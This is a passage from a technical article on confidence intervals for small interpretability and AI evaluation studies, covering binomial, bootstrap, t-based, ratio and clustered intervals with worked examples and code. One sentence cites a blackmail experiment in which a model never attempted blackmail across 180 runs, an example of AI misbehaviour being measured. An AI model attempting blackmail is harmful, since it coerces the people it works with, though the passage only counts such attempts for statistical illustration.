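because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three: after no cases in $n$ items, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on the true rate. For 0 of 20 it gives 15%.

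The Wilson and exact upper limits for the same result are 16% and 17%. They are slightly higher mainly because a two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for error at each end, whereas the rule of three puts the full 5% at the upper end. A paper should state which kind of limit it uses, but under either kind, twenty results without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of one in seven. To claim a rate below 1%, a team needs about 300 items with no failures.

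The choice of n from the previous section has a large effect on the interval. In the blackmail experiment, the unmodified model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, thirty on each of six prompts. For the average rate on those prompts, n is 180 and the Wilson upper limit is about 2%. For a claim about new scenarios of the same type, n is six, and the upper limit on the share of prompts that would produce an attempt in thirty runs is 39%.

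### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Each coverage figure so far is for a single true rate. A researcher doesn't know the true rate, so it also helps to see how each method performs over a range of rates.

In the simulations described earlier, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and used datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. Even with 100 items, 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They were also wider than they needed to be for that coverage. An interval can have both problems when part of its width covers implausible rates, as in the 7-of-10 example, where the Wald interval includes rates near 98% that the data practically rule out. Wilson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals had coverage close to the stated level at all four sizes, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

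The good result for the Bayesian interval is less impressive than it looks, because its average coverage is 95% by construction if the true rates come from the same uniform distribution that it uses as its prior. The paper's additional simulations are a fairer test. In some of them, the true rates cluster around 17%, 50% or 83%, and this mismatch with the prior makes the Bayesian intervals too wide in small samples. That is safer than making them too narrow, and the problem fades fairly quickly as n grows.

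Averaging over all rates can also hide poor coverage at particular ones. Arawjo therefore fixed twelve true rates, from 2% to 98%, and drew 2,000 samples for each combination of rate and sample size. This makes it possible to report the worst coverage as well as the average.

| Method | Coverage at n = 15 | Average coverage, all sizes | Worst combination | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69% | 83% | 17% | 18 points |
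| Wilson | 96% | 95% | 91% | 21 points |
| Jeffreys | 96% | 96% | 89% | 20 points |
| Clopper-Pearson | 99% | 98% | 95% | 23 points |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 97% | 95% | 81% | 21 points |

The Wald interval's 69% coverage depends heavily on which true rates are in the set. Seven of the twelve are at most 10% or at least 90%, where the interval does worst. At a true rate of 2%, 74% of samples of 15 items contain no successes, and each of those samples produces a zero-width interval that misses the true rate. At a true rate of 50%, the exact coverage with 15 items is 88%, which is well above 69% but still too low.

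Confidence intervals are harder to construct for success rates near 0% or 100%, and such rates are common enough in interpretability to matter. Researchers often choose prompts on which an intervention nearly always works, and they hope that a control almost never does.

Arawjo also tested the intervals on real data by drawing small random samples from the results of large benchmarks and treating the full benchmark's score as the true rate. The results came from 15 model-benchmark pairs in a public collection and from new runs of six models on nine benchmarks. With 15 items, Wald coverage was 85% and Wilson coverage was 96%. The 85% is probably the better guide for ordinary test sets, and the 69% for sets with many extreme rates. Neither figure accounts for error from hand-picking prompts, because every sample was random.

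Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from Student's t distribution, a common remedy for small samples, barely helps here. In the same simulations, it raised coverage at 15 items only from 69% to 72%, because a standard error of zero stays zero whatever the multiplier. Bootstrap intervals have the same weakness, because resampling a set of ten successes always gives ten successes.

The Wilson interval also has low coverage at some true rates close to, but not among, the twelve rates. After one success in ten, it starts at 1.8%. If the true rate is 1.7%, only samples with no successes produce an interval that contains it, so coverage is 84%. The uniform-prior interval has the same problem at a slightly higher rate. It starts at 2.3% after one success in ten, so its coverage is only 82% at a true rate of 2%. This probably explains its poor worst case in the table.

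### Which interval to use

The Wilson interval is the best default for a single success rate in a small study. It needs no prior, stays between 0 and 1, and has coverage close to 95% at most true rates. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it, as does Arawjo. Brown and colleagues recommend either Wilson or Jeffreys for small n, and the Agresti-Coull interval for larger n. Avoiding Wald's failures usually doesn't require a wider interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found that three of the four alternatives they studied were shorter on average than Wald, except when the true rate was near 0 or 1, where Wald is short because it often collapses to zero width.

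The exact interval is easiest to justify when too narrow an interval would do real harm. If a team claims that removing a component almost never disables a model's refusals, and someone will rely on this when deploying the model, guaranteed coverage at every true rate is worth having. In Arawjo's simulations, the exact interval was about 10% wider than the Wilson interval on average. Since width shrinks with the square root of n, a team would need roughly 20% more items to offset this.

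Bayesian intervals are the natural choice when the team wants a direct probability. For 14 of 24 with a uniform prior, there is a 79% probability that the true rate is above one half. The approach extends to odds ratios, clustered items and other cases that simple formulas don't cover, so Bowyer and colleagues favour it for those. The usual objection is that somebody has to choose the prior. For 14 of 24, uniform and Jeffreys priors give the same rounded interval. For 0 of 20, the upper limit is 16% with the uniform prior and 12% with the Jeffreys prior, so the team has to report which prior it used.

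Arawjo found that Wilson and Jeffreys intervals performed similarly. Each interval's score was its width plus a penalty that grew with how far it missed the true rate. Jeffreys did slightly better on the simulated data and Wilson on the real benchmarks. Arawjo chose Wilson mainly to stay with non-Bayesian methods, so a team that already uses Jeffreys has no strong reason to switch.

None of these arguments supports using the Wald interval, even for large samples. Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that it works well with thousands of items, but they do not give a safe minimum size because that depends on the case. The alternatives are just as easy to compute and do no worse at large n, so there is no need to find one.

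A team should choose its method before seeing the results. Otherwise it could compute all five intervals for 0 of 20 and publish the one with an upper limit of 12%. Reporting k and n with the interval also protects against this, because any reader can then recompute the interval.

### How many items a given precision takes

The table below gives half the total width of a 95% Wilson interval for two observed rates, and the upper limit when no item succeeds. The column for an observed rate of 90% also applies to 10%, by symmetry.

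| n | Half-width at 50% | Half-width at 90% | Upper limit after 0/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 points | 19 points | 28% |
| 20 | 20 points | 14 points | 16% |
| 30 | 17 points | 11 points | 11% |
| 50 | 13 points | 9 points | 7% |
| 100 | 10 points | 6 points | 4% |
| 200 | 7 points | 4 points | 2% |
| 400 | 5 points | 3 points | 1% |

A team without pilot data should plan with the 50% column, since that is where the interval is widest. For a desired half-width $h$, the required number of items is

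$$n \approx \left(\frac{0.98}{h}\right)^2 - 3.84.$$

A confidence interval with a half-width of 10 percentage points requires 93 independent items, and a half-width of 5 points requires 381. If the prompts come in families, more prompts are needed because those within a family are not independent.

Many studies need an interval that excludes a particular value more than they need a narrow one. Suppose a team wants to show that an ablation works on most prompts of a certain kind, and the true success rate is 70%. With 25 prompts, at least 18 must succeed for the Wilson interval to lie entirely above 50%, and the chance of that is only 51%. With 50 prompts, at least 32 must succeed, and the chance rises to 86%.

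## Bootstrap intervals for an average effect

Intervals for a success rate use the fact that a count of successes follows a binomial distribution. An average effect, such as the mean change in a logit difference after an ablation, has no such known distribution, because the effects on individual prompts may be spread evenly or bunch near zero with a few very large exceptions. The bootstrap avoids assuming a distribution by using the observed effects in place of the population. This makes it popular in small studies, but with a few dozen items the older and simpler t-interval usually does better.

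### The algorithm

For a mean effect over n independent items, the researcher takes these steps:

1. Draw n items at random from the n observed ones, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Compute the mean effect of this resample.
3. Repeat both steps 10,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 10,000 means as the limits of a 95% interval.

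Statisticians call the result the percentile interval. The standard deviation of the 10,000 means is the bootstrap standard error. If a study runs each prompt thirty times, the researcher first averages each prompt's runs and then redraws prompts. If the prompts come in families, the researcher has to redraw whole families, as the next section explains.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, uses a student's record of television commercials as an example. Ten half-hours of basic cable averaged 9.2 minutes of commercials each, with a bootstrap percentile interval of 8.4 to 10.0 minutes for the mean.

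The resampled means centre on the observed mean, not the true mean, so extra resamples reduce simulation noise but don't improve the estimate. Hesterberg considers 1,000 resamples enough for a rough answer and recommends 10,000 or more when accuracy matters. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 for every bootstrap interval, but on small yes-or-no datasets these intervals still had coverage well below the stated level, as did the Wald interval.

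### Why the interval is too narrow

Resampling cannot add values that the original sample lacks. If an ablation has an enormous effect on one prompt in 20 and almost none on the rest, about 29% of samples of 24 prompts will include none of the strongly affected prompts.

The interval is also too narrow when the sample is typical. The variance of a value drawn from the sample is $\frac{1}{n}\sum(x_i-\bar x)^2$. The usual estimate of the population variance, $s^2$, divides by $n-1$ instead. The bootstrap standard error of the mean is therefore

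$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}\cdot\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

which is 5% too small for ten items. In the television example it is 0.416 minutes, against 0.441 from the ordinary formula.

A second shortfall comes from the percentiles. For roughly symmetric data, they lie about 1.96 bootstrap standard errors either side of the mean. That would be right if the researcher knew the population's standard deviation, but in a small sample the estimate $s$ can be well off, and the interval should reach further to allow for this. With ten items from a normal distribution, the right multiplier is 2.26. Hesterberg's figures for normally distributed data give the combined effect:

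| Items | Standard error, relative to the usual formula | 1.96, relative to the right multiplier | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.706 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.866 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.936 | 93% |
| 40 | 0.987 | 0.969 | 94% |
| 80 | 0.994 | 0.985 | 94% |

The shortfall is larger if the researcher resamples separately within small groups, because it then depends on the size of each group. Hesterberg recalls a British government survey with two people in each group, where the bootstrap standard error was 29% too small.

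### Nine successes in ten

For a yes-or-no outcome, the researcher can work out the bootstrap without a computer. Each draw from the sample is a success with probability $k/n$, so the number of successes in a resample follows a binomial distribution with that rate. The bootstrap replaces the unknown true rate with the observed one, the same substitution that makes the Wald interval unreliable.

When nine of ten trials succeed, about 35% of bootstrap resamples contain only successes ($0.9^{10}$, the probability that all ten draws miss the single failure), so the upper limit is 100%. Six or fewer successes occur in 1.3% of resamples and seven or fewer in 7.0%, so the lower limit, the 2.5th percentile, is seven successes. The percentile interval is therefore 70% to 100%, compared with 60% to 98% for the Wilson interval.

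For nine successes in ten, the bootstrap interval includes a true rate of 100%, which the one failure rules out, and excludes 65%. But if the true rate were 65%, about one in twelve studies of this size would still produce nine or more successes.

After ten successes in ten, the bootstrap interval has zero width, like the Wald interval. The bootstrap is less harmful when the success rate is nearer 50%. For the invented study's 14 of 24, it gives 38% to 79%, close to the Wilson interval of 39% to 76%.

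### BCa, studentised and smooth versions

Statisticians have developed several variants, each of which repairs a different fault.

The bias-corrected and accelerated interval (BCa) uses the same resamples but different percentiles. It shifts the percentiles if the share of resampled estimates below the observed one differs noticeably from half, or if the data are skewed. Hesterberg notes that BCa does not correct for the narrowness described above. His own "expanded" percentile interval corrects for narrowness but not for skewness. It uses the 0.9th and 99.1st percentiles for ten items and the 1.6th and 98.4th for twenty.

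The studentised bootstrap, or bootstrap t, allows for the fact that the standard error also varies from sample to sample. For each resample, the researcher computes

$$t^* = \frac{\bar x^* - \bar x}{SE^*},$$

where $\bar x^*$ and $SE^*$ are the resample's own mean and standard error. If $q_{0.025}$ and $q_{0.975}$ are the percentiles of $t^*$, the interval runs from $\bar x - q_{0.975}\,SE$ to $\bar x - q_{0.025}\,SE$. The upper percentile sets the lower limit.

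This version handles skewed data well. When a sample contains a few very large effects, the interval has to extend further up, towards the long tail, to contain the true mean often enough. This is because another sample could easily have missed such effects, which would have made both its mean and its standard error too small. A researcher may want to extend the interval further down instead, suspecting that the large effects have inflated the mean. The percentile interval makes only about a third of the necessary correction for skewness.

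The smooth bootstrap adds a little random noise to every value it draws. If the noise has standard deviation $s/\sqrt n$, the variance of a drawn value becomes $\frac{n-1}{n}s^2 + \frac{1}{n}s^2 = s^2$, which removes the bias in the standard error exactly. But the noise can produce impossible values, such as a probability above 1.

### Coverage with 15 items

Arawjo included all four versions in the simulations described in the previous section. The table gives the share of nominal 95% intervals, each computed from 15 items, that contained the true value. The last column is for the average difference between two scores on the same item, which is the form most intervention effects take.

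| Method | Yes or no | Continuous, 0 to 1 | Five-point scale | Difference between two continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 86.2% | 92.1% | 91.7% |
| BCa | 67.8% | 87.4% | 92.1% | 91.1% |
| Studentised bootstrap | 59.8% | 88.8% | 96.6% | 94.2% |
| Smooth bootstrap | 72.2% | 88.8% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| t-interval | 72.2% | 87.9% | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| Logit-transformed t-interval | not tested | 95.4% | 96.1% | 95.1% |

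On the five-point scale, the percentile interval's narrowness is enough to explain its 92% coverage, since the calculation behind the earlier table gives the same figure for 15 normally distributed items. Correcting the narrowness with the t-interval removes most of the error.

On continuous scores, the same correction raises coverage only from 86% to 88%, so most of the error must come from something else. Many of the simulated distributions are heavily skewed or concentrated at one end of the scale, and in one of them 70% of the scores are zero. A small sample from these can easily miss the uncommon values that determine the mean. When Arawjo draws the 15 items from real benchmark results, coverage is higher, at 92% for the percentile interval and 93% for the t-interval.

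The studentised bootstrap does worst on yes-or-no data. In some resamples, all or nearly all the values are the same, so the standard error is zero or close to it and $t^*$ is undefined or enormous. This probably explains why the method does worse here than in Hesterberg's simulations, where it was the most accurate interval overall. Hesterberg drew from smooth distributions, in which exact ties don't occur.

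### The t-interval and its logit version

The t-interval for a mean is

$$\bar x \pm t_{n-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where the multiplier $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution. For a 95% interval it is 2.26 with ten items, 2.07 with 24 and 1.98 with 100. In the television example, it gives 8.2 to 10.2 minutes, which is about a quarter wider than the percentile interval.

```python
import numpy as np
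from scipy.stats import t

# effects: one number per independent item
n = len(effects)
mean = np.mean(effects)
se = np.std(effects, ddof=1) / np.sqrt(n)
half = t.ppf(0.975, n - 1) * se
interval = (mean - half, mean + half)
```

Leaving out `ddof=1` makes NumPy divide by $n$ instead of $n-1$, which reproduces the bootstrap's narrow standard error.

The t-interval is symmetric, so it can extend past the limits of a bounded score. Suppose the average probability of the correct answer over 15 prompts is 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The t-interval is 0.81 to 1.03, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

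The logit-transformed t-interval avoids this by computing the limits on a scale that has no ends. The logit of a number $m$ between 0 and 1 is $\ln\frac{m}{1-m}$. It goes to minus infinity as $m$ approaches 0 and to plus infinity as $m$ approaches 1. (These are not the logits that a language model gives to tokens.) In its standard form, the method transforms the mean and rescales the standard error to match:

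$$\ln\frac{\bar x}{1-\bar x} \pm t_{n-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt n\,\bar x(1-\bar x)}.$$

Converting both limits back gives an interval inside 0 to 1. In the example, the interval is 0.72 to 0.98. It extends much further towards the middle of the scale, where the true mean is likely to be if the sample missed some low scores. If all the scores are equal, the standard error is zero and the method fails, so Arawjo uses the Clopper-Pearson interval instead.

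Any score with fixed limits can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so adding one and halving the result rescales it. The limits must come from the definition of the measure. Using the smallest and largest observed effects instead would confine the interval to the range of the sample, and two extreme items would set the scale.

### Effects without fixed limits

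A logit difference has no fixed limits, so the logit version does not apply, and Arawjo's simulations cover only bounded scores. The plain t-interval is the best default if the effects are roughly symmetric. It is exact for normally distributed effects. Real effects are never exactly normal, but Hesterberg argues that its wider multiplier also helps for other distributions.

For skewed effects, Hesterberg gives an adjusted version that needs no resampling:

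$$\bar x + \frac{s}{\sqrt n}\left(\kappa\,(1+2t_{n-1}^2) \pm t_{n-1}\right), \qquad \kappa = \frac{\text{skewness}}{6\sqrt n}.$$

Suppose the ablation in the invented study lowers the logit difference between refusing and complying by 1.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0 and a skewness of 1. If the 24 prompts were independent, the t-interval would be 0.96 to 2.64 and the skewness-adjusted interval 1.09 to 2.78. The skewness is a rough estimate, and the simplest formula tends to underestimate it in small samples, so the adjustment is usually too small.

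Hesterberg also says that when data follow an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, t-intervals need about 5,000 items, not the 30 of textbook advice, to miss the true value on each side between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time. By the same standard, the studentised bootstrap needs about 100 items and the skewness-adjusted interval about 220. This standard is much stricter than overall coverage near 95%, which can be reached with 15 items. With skewed data, an interval can miss almost entirely on one side and still have respectable overall coverage. A team that wants to claim a minimum effect should care about the error rate on each side, because its claim relies on one end of the interval.

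### Whether to bootstrap below 100 items

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap confidence intervals with fewer than 100 items, which contradicts much existing advice. Arawjo cites Dragicevic, who recommended bootstrap intervals to researchers in human-computer interaction, and Baltes and colleagues, who suggest bootstrap comparisons in their guidelines for software engineers. In an earlier description of evalstats, Arawjo's software package, the smooth bootstrap was the default for comparing prompts on anything other than yes-or-no data, because it had outperformed the other bootstrap methods in simulations.

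For differences between continuous scores, the t-interval is at least as good as the smooth bootstrap, the older default, and takes one line of arithmetic. The smooth bootstrap had some support because its coverage is 95% for these differences even with 15 items. But it is slightly wider than the t-interval in that setting, and its coverage rises to 96% with 100 items. It also does poorly on single continuous scores.

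Hesterberg advocates the bootstrap, but he says people have it backward when they use it for small samples and classical formulas for large ones. For exponential data, the t-interval is more accurate than the bootstrap percentile interval for samples of up to 34 items, and less accurate for larger samples.

The limit of 100 items is a sensible rule for choosing a method but too strict for judging a published result. With 50 items, the percentile interval has 94% coverage for differences between continuous scores, which is too close to the nominal 95% to justify rejecting a finding. For roughly symmetric effects, a reader can correct a published percentile interval by increasing the distance from the estimate to each endpoint by about 13% for 15 items, 8% for 24 and 5% for 40. This doesn't work for success rates near 0% or 100%, where the reader should compute a Wilson interval from the counts.

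### Medians and areas under curves

The bootstrap's advantage is that the same four steps work for almost any statistic. For example, Hesterberg's colleagues at Google estimate the average number of words per search query in each country by dividing total words by total queries, then bootstrap over users to estimate how much that ratio varies.

For a median, the bootstrap is usable but not essential, because an exact interval is easy to find. Each item has an even chance of falling below the true median, so with 24 items the range from the 7th smallest to the 7th largest value contains the median 97.7% of the time. With an odd number of items, the median of a resample is always one of the observed values, so the bootstrap distribution is lumpy and looks very different from the true sampling distribution. The percentile interval is still reasonable, because the exact interval also ends on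 observed values.

The method for computing an interval for an area under a curve depends on whether each prompt has its own curve. If it does, as when a researcher plots the model's performance on each prompt while ablating more and more components, the average area is an ordinary mean, and a t-interval will do. The area under a probe's ROC curve exists only for the whole set of examples. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen example with the property scores higher than one without it. Formulas for its standard error exist, but many researchers bootstrap it by resampling the two groups of examples separately. If the probe separates the groups perfectly, it also does so in every resample, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

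For other statistics that are not averages, such as the F-score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms), Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model of the underlying counts. With few items, this works better than the bootstrap if a suitable model can be specified.

The bootstrap fails for a maximum, such as the largest effect in the set. With 24 items, 64% of resamples contain the item with the largest effect and so give exactly the observed maximum, and the rest give a lower value.

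### Fraction of behaviour recovered

Activation patching studies often report how much of the model's original behaviour a patch restores. For item $i$, let $b_i$ be the gap between the clean and corrupted runs on some measure, usually a logit difference, and let $a_i$ be the part of that gap that the patch closes. The fraction recovered is $a_i/b_i$, which is 0 if the patch closes none of the gap and 1 if it closes all of it.

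There are two ways to average this over items:

$$\text{mean of ratios} = \frac1n\sum_i\frac{a_i}{b_i}, \qquad \text{ratio of means} = \frac{\sum_i a_i}{\sum_i b_i}.$$

The ratio of means is also an average of the individual fractions, but it weights each one by its gap $b_i$. A prompt on which the corruption changed the output a great deal therefore counts for more. The mean of ratios treats all prompts equally, which sounds fairer but is risky when some gap is close to zero. In this invented example, the fifth prompt barely responds to the corruption:

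| Prompt | Gap between clean and corrupted | Part closed by the patch | Fraction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 70% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 80% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 600% |

The mean of ratios is 180%, although only the fifth prompt has a ratio above 80%. The ratio of means is 78%. If the fifth gap were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the mean of ratios would fall to −60%, while the ratio of means would rise to 79%.

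The mean of ratios is still unreliable when bootstrapped. Its percentile interval is 72% to 390%, because the mean of each resample depends mostly on how many copies of the fifth prompt it contains. The interval for the ratio of means is 71% to 96%, as long as the researcher resamples whole prompts, keeping each $a_i$ with its own $b_i$.

Even the second interval is too narrow with five prompts. Fieller's interval is an alternative that, like Wilson's, keeps every candidate fraction the data don't rule out. For a candidate $r$, the researcher computes $a_i - r\,b_i$ on each prompt and includes $r$ if the t-interval for the average of these differences contains zero. Here the resulting interval is 69% to 125%. The same method can check a claim such as "the patch recovers more than half of the behaviour". When the average gap is clearly positive, the data support this claim if the t-interval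 for the average of $a_i - 0.5\,b_i$ lies entirely above zero.

Both methods need an average gap that is clearly different from zero. Otherwise some resamples will have a total gap near zero or of the opposite sign, and Fieller's interval can become infinitely wide. An infinitely wide interval is correct when there may be no behaviour to recover.

A small gap usually means the corruption didn't remove the behaviour on that prompt, so the prompt is a poor test of the patch. Excluding such prompts is reasonable if the team sets a minimum gap in advance, applies it using only the clean and corrupted runs, and reports how many prompts it removed. Clipping individual fractions to between 0% and 100% is harder to defend, because it hides patches that overshoot or push the model the wrong way. It would also turn the fifth prompt's meaningless 600% into an apparently perfect recovery.

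## Results by prompt family

The Wilson interval and the t-interval both assume the items are independent. The 24 prompts in the invented study come from four templates, so the interval of 39% to 76% for its 14 successes is probably too narrow. The size of the error depends on how similar the results are within a prompt family, and on whether the team wants to make a claim about these four templates or about templates in general.

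### Why prompts from one template agree

Six prompts built from one template share most of their tokens, usually in the same order, and often end with the same few words. Anything in the shared text that helps or hinders the ablation does so for all six. For example, if the template asks for "a numbered list of steps" and the model refuses such requests without using the ablated direction, the team will record six failures with a single cause.

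Text that is irrelevant to the task can change a model's accuracy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) made small changes to the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks, such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases, that left the correct answers unchanged. Adding five quotation marks at each end of the question lowered the average accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, from 43% to 22%, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 by about two points. If one of a team's four templates had a similar quirk, it would affect all the prompts built from that template together.

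Prompts can form a family without sharing a template. Miller's examples are benchmarks with several questions about one passage, and a benchmark with each question translated into many languages. Prompts on one topic or by one author can also form a family.

### The design effect

Suppose each family has its own long-run success rate. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of these rates between families, and $\sigma^2$ the average variance of single outcomes within a family. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between families:

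$$\rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The intraclass correlation is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same family. It is 0 if all families have the same success rate, and 1 if every prompt in a family always gives the same result.

For $F$ families of $m$ prompts each, the variance of the overall success rate is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{F}+\frac{\sigma^2}{Fm} = \frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2}{Fm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

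The left-hand side has the same form as the earlier formula for prompts and repeated runs, with families in place of prompts and prompts in place of runs. The fraction on the right is the variance the estimate would have if all $Fm$ prompts were independent. Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would give the same variance.

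| How the team writes 24 prompts | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 families of 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 12 families of 2 | 22 | 16 |
| 8 families of 3 | 20 | 12 |
| 4 families of 6 | 16 | 7 |
| 2 families of 12 | 11 | 4 |

The effective sample size can't exceed $F/\rho$, no matter how many prompts the team adds to each family. With four templates and ρ = 0.5, that limit is eight.

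Few interpretability papers report ρ, but the results of Romanou and colleagues suggest its size for rewordings of a single question. They split the variance in a model's correctness into variance between questions and variance between versions of the same question. In most of the open-weight models, about half of the variance was between versions, so ρ was about 0.5. The true correlation may be slightly higher, because each version ran only once and any randomness in the answers counts as disagreement between versions. Prompts that share a template but ask about different things probably agree less than rewordings of one question.

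### The clustered standard error for 24 prompts

The clustered standard error takes agreement within families into account without requiring a separate estimate of ρ. If family $f$ has $k_f$ successes on $m_f$ prompts, and the overall success rate on all $n$ prompts is $\hat p$, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_f \left(k_f - m_f\,\hat p\right)^2}.$$

Each bracket is a family's number of successes minus the number predicted by the overall rate. If outcomes within a family are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error, but if they tend to match, the deviations add up and the standard error is larger. Miller describes the formula as a "sliding scale" between treating each prompt as an observation and treating each family as a single observation.

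At the overall rate of 58% in the invented study, each family would have 3.5 successes. The four families had 6, 5, 2 and 1, so the deviations are 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −2.5. Their squares add up to 17, which gives a standard error of $\sqrt{17}/24$, or 0.17. This is too small with so few families, for the same reason that the bootstrap standard error is too small with few items. The usual correction multiplies the variance by $F/(F-1)$, here 4/3, which raises the standard error to 0.20.

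The ordinary formula gives 0.10, so clustering roughly doubles the standard error. The variance is 3.9 times as large, so the 24 prompts carry about as much information as six independent ones.

Estimating ρ first gives a similar answer. The variance of the four family rates is 0.157. Chance variation within families accounts for about 0.025 of this, which leaves 0.132 for $\tau^2$. The variance within families is 0.15, so ρ is 0.132/0.282, or 0.47. The design effect is then 3.3 and the effective sample size about seven.

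Both figures are imprecise. A rough 95% interval for ρ, from a formula for normally distributed data, runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so the 24 prompts could be equivalent to anywhere from 4 to 16 independent prompts.

When the families are the same size, the corrected clustered standard error equals the ordinary standard error of the four family rates. The matching t-interval has three degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 3.18, which gives 58% plus or minus 63 points. This interval runs from −5% to 121%, so it includes every possible success rate.

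### New prompts or new families

The t-interval is so wide because it is for a claim about new templates, and the team tried only four. A claim about new prompts from the same four templates needs far less evidence. For that claim, differences between the families add no uncertainty, because the same four families would appear in any repeat of the study. Only the variation within them matters, and for four families of equal size the standard error is

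$$\frac{1}{F}\sqrt{\sum_f\frac{\hat p_f(1-\hat p_f)}{m-1}},$$

where $\hat p_f$ is the success rate in family $f$. In the invented study this is 8 points, and a t-interval with 20 degrees of freedom runs from 42% to 75%. The formula shares a fault with the Wald interval, since family A's six successes out of six add nothing to the sum, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

The textbook standard error of 10 points is therefore too large for claims about new prompts from these templates (8 points) and too small for claims about new templates (20 points).

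Statisticians call the families fixed in the narrower claim and random in the broader one. The "fixed-effect fallacy" mentioned earlier comes from a long argument in psychology over this distinction. In 1973, Clark criticised studies of language for treating their words as a fixed effect. Suppose a psychologist finds that people recognise 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, and tests the difference using only the variation between people. The result may hold for people in general, but only for those 40 words, and a different 40 could reverse it.

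Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments of this kind. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation among people alone, or among words alone, gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. The stricter tests that allowed for both were very conservative when the words differed little. Raaijmakers (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, says that Clark's critique profoundly affected how researchers analysed such data over the following two decades, and sets out to correct common misconceptions about it.

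Prompt templates, like Clark's words, are a sample from a larger set. If a team computes its interval from variation within four prompt families, its evidence covers only those four ways of phrasing a request.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the decision to cluster depends on how the researchers drew the sample or assigned the treatment. Outcomes in economic data are correlated within age groups as well as within regions, so correlation alone can't explain why economists cluster by region and not by age group. By the same argument, agreement among prompts in a group is not enough reason to cluster by that group.

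If a team draws 24 requests at random from a log of user traffic and then sorts them by topic, the ordinary standard error is right for a claim about that traffic. Requests on the same topic may well give similar results, but each was drawn separately. A team that instead chooses four templates and writes six prompts for each needs to cluster the standard error by template for a claim about new templates, because it sampled the templates first.

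Whichever claim the team makes, the most useful thing to report is the count for each family:

| Family | Successes | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 6 | 100% | 61–100% |
| B | 5 of 6 | 83% | 44–97% |
| C | 2 of 6 | 33% | 10–70% |
| D | 1 of 6 | 17% | 3–56% |

Each interval is for new prompts from that template. All four are wide, but those for A and D don't overlap. Only 1.3% of the ways to distribute 14 successes among the 24 prompts give family counts at least this uneven, which is fairly good evidence that the ablation's success depends on the template. It doesn't show what distinguishes A and B from C and D. A team that looks for a difference afterwards will find several, because any two pairs of templates differ in many ways.

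### Intervals when families are few

The clustered standard error is reliable when there are many families. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on small simulated datasets. They drew an overall success rate from a uniform distribution, drew each family's rate from around that value, and then generated yes-or-no outcomes. A second random quantity, $d$, controlled the spread of the family rates. In this model ρ equals $1/(1+d)$, which averages about 0.6 under their distribution for $d$. This is strong clustering, but it is close to the estimate for the invented study.

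In small samples, 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate less than 95% of the time, whether they used the ordinary or the clustered standard error. Clustering doesn't fix the Wald interval's existing faults. For example, the standard error is still zero if every prompt in every family succeeds. The clustered standard error is also a poor estimate of the real spread when there are few families.

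Only a hierarchical Bayesian model, which has the same structure as the simulation, had the right coverage at every sample size. Family $t$ has success rate $\theta_t$, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters $d\theta$ and $d(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the overall rate. The prior is uniform for $\theta$ and Gamma(1,1) for $d$. To fit the model, the researcher draws many pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from the priors, weights each pair by how well it predicts the observed family counts, and resamples $\theta$ according to those weights.

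```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import betabinom

k = [6, 5, 2, 1]        # successes in each family
m = [6, 6, 6, 6]        # prompts in each family

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
theta = rng.uniform(size=200_000)
d = rng.gamma(1, 1, size=200_000)
weight = np.ones_like(theta)
for k_f, m_f in zip(k, m):
    weight *= betabinom.pmf(k_f, m_f, d * theta, d * (1 - theta))

draws = rng.choice(theta, size=20_000, p=weight / weight.sum())
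interval = np.percentile(draws, [2.5, 97.5])
```

For the invented study, this gives a credible interval of about 28% to 85%.

As in the simpler simulations, the data came from the model's own priors, which favors the model. However, Bowyer and colleagues report that with mismatched priors, its coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the textbook methods. With four families, the prior for $d$ still noticeably affects the interval width, so a paper that uses this method should state both priors.

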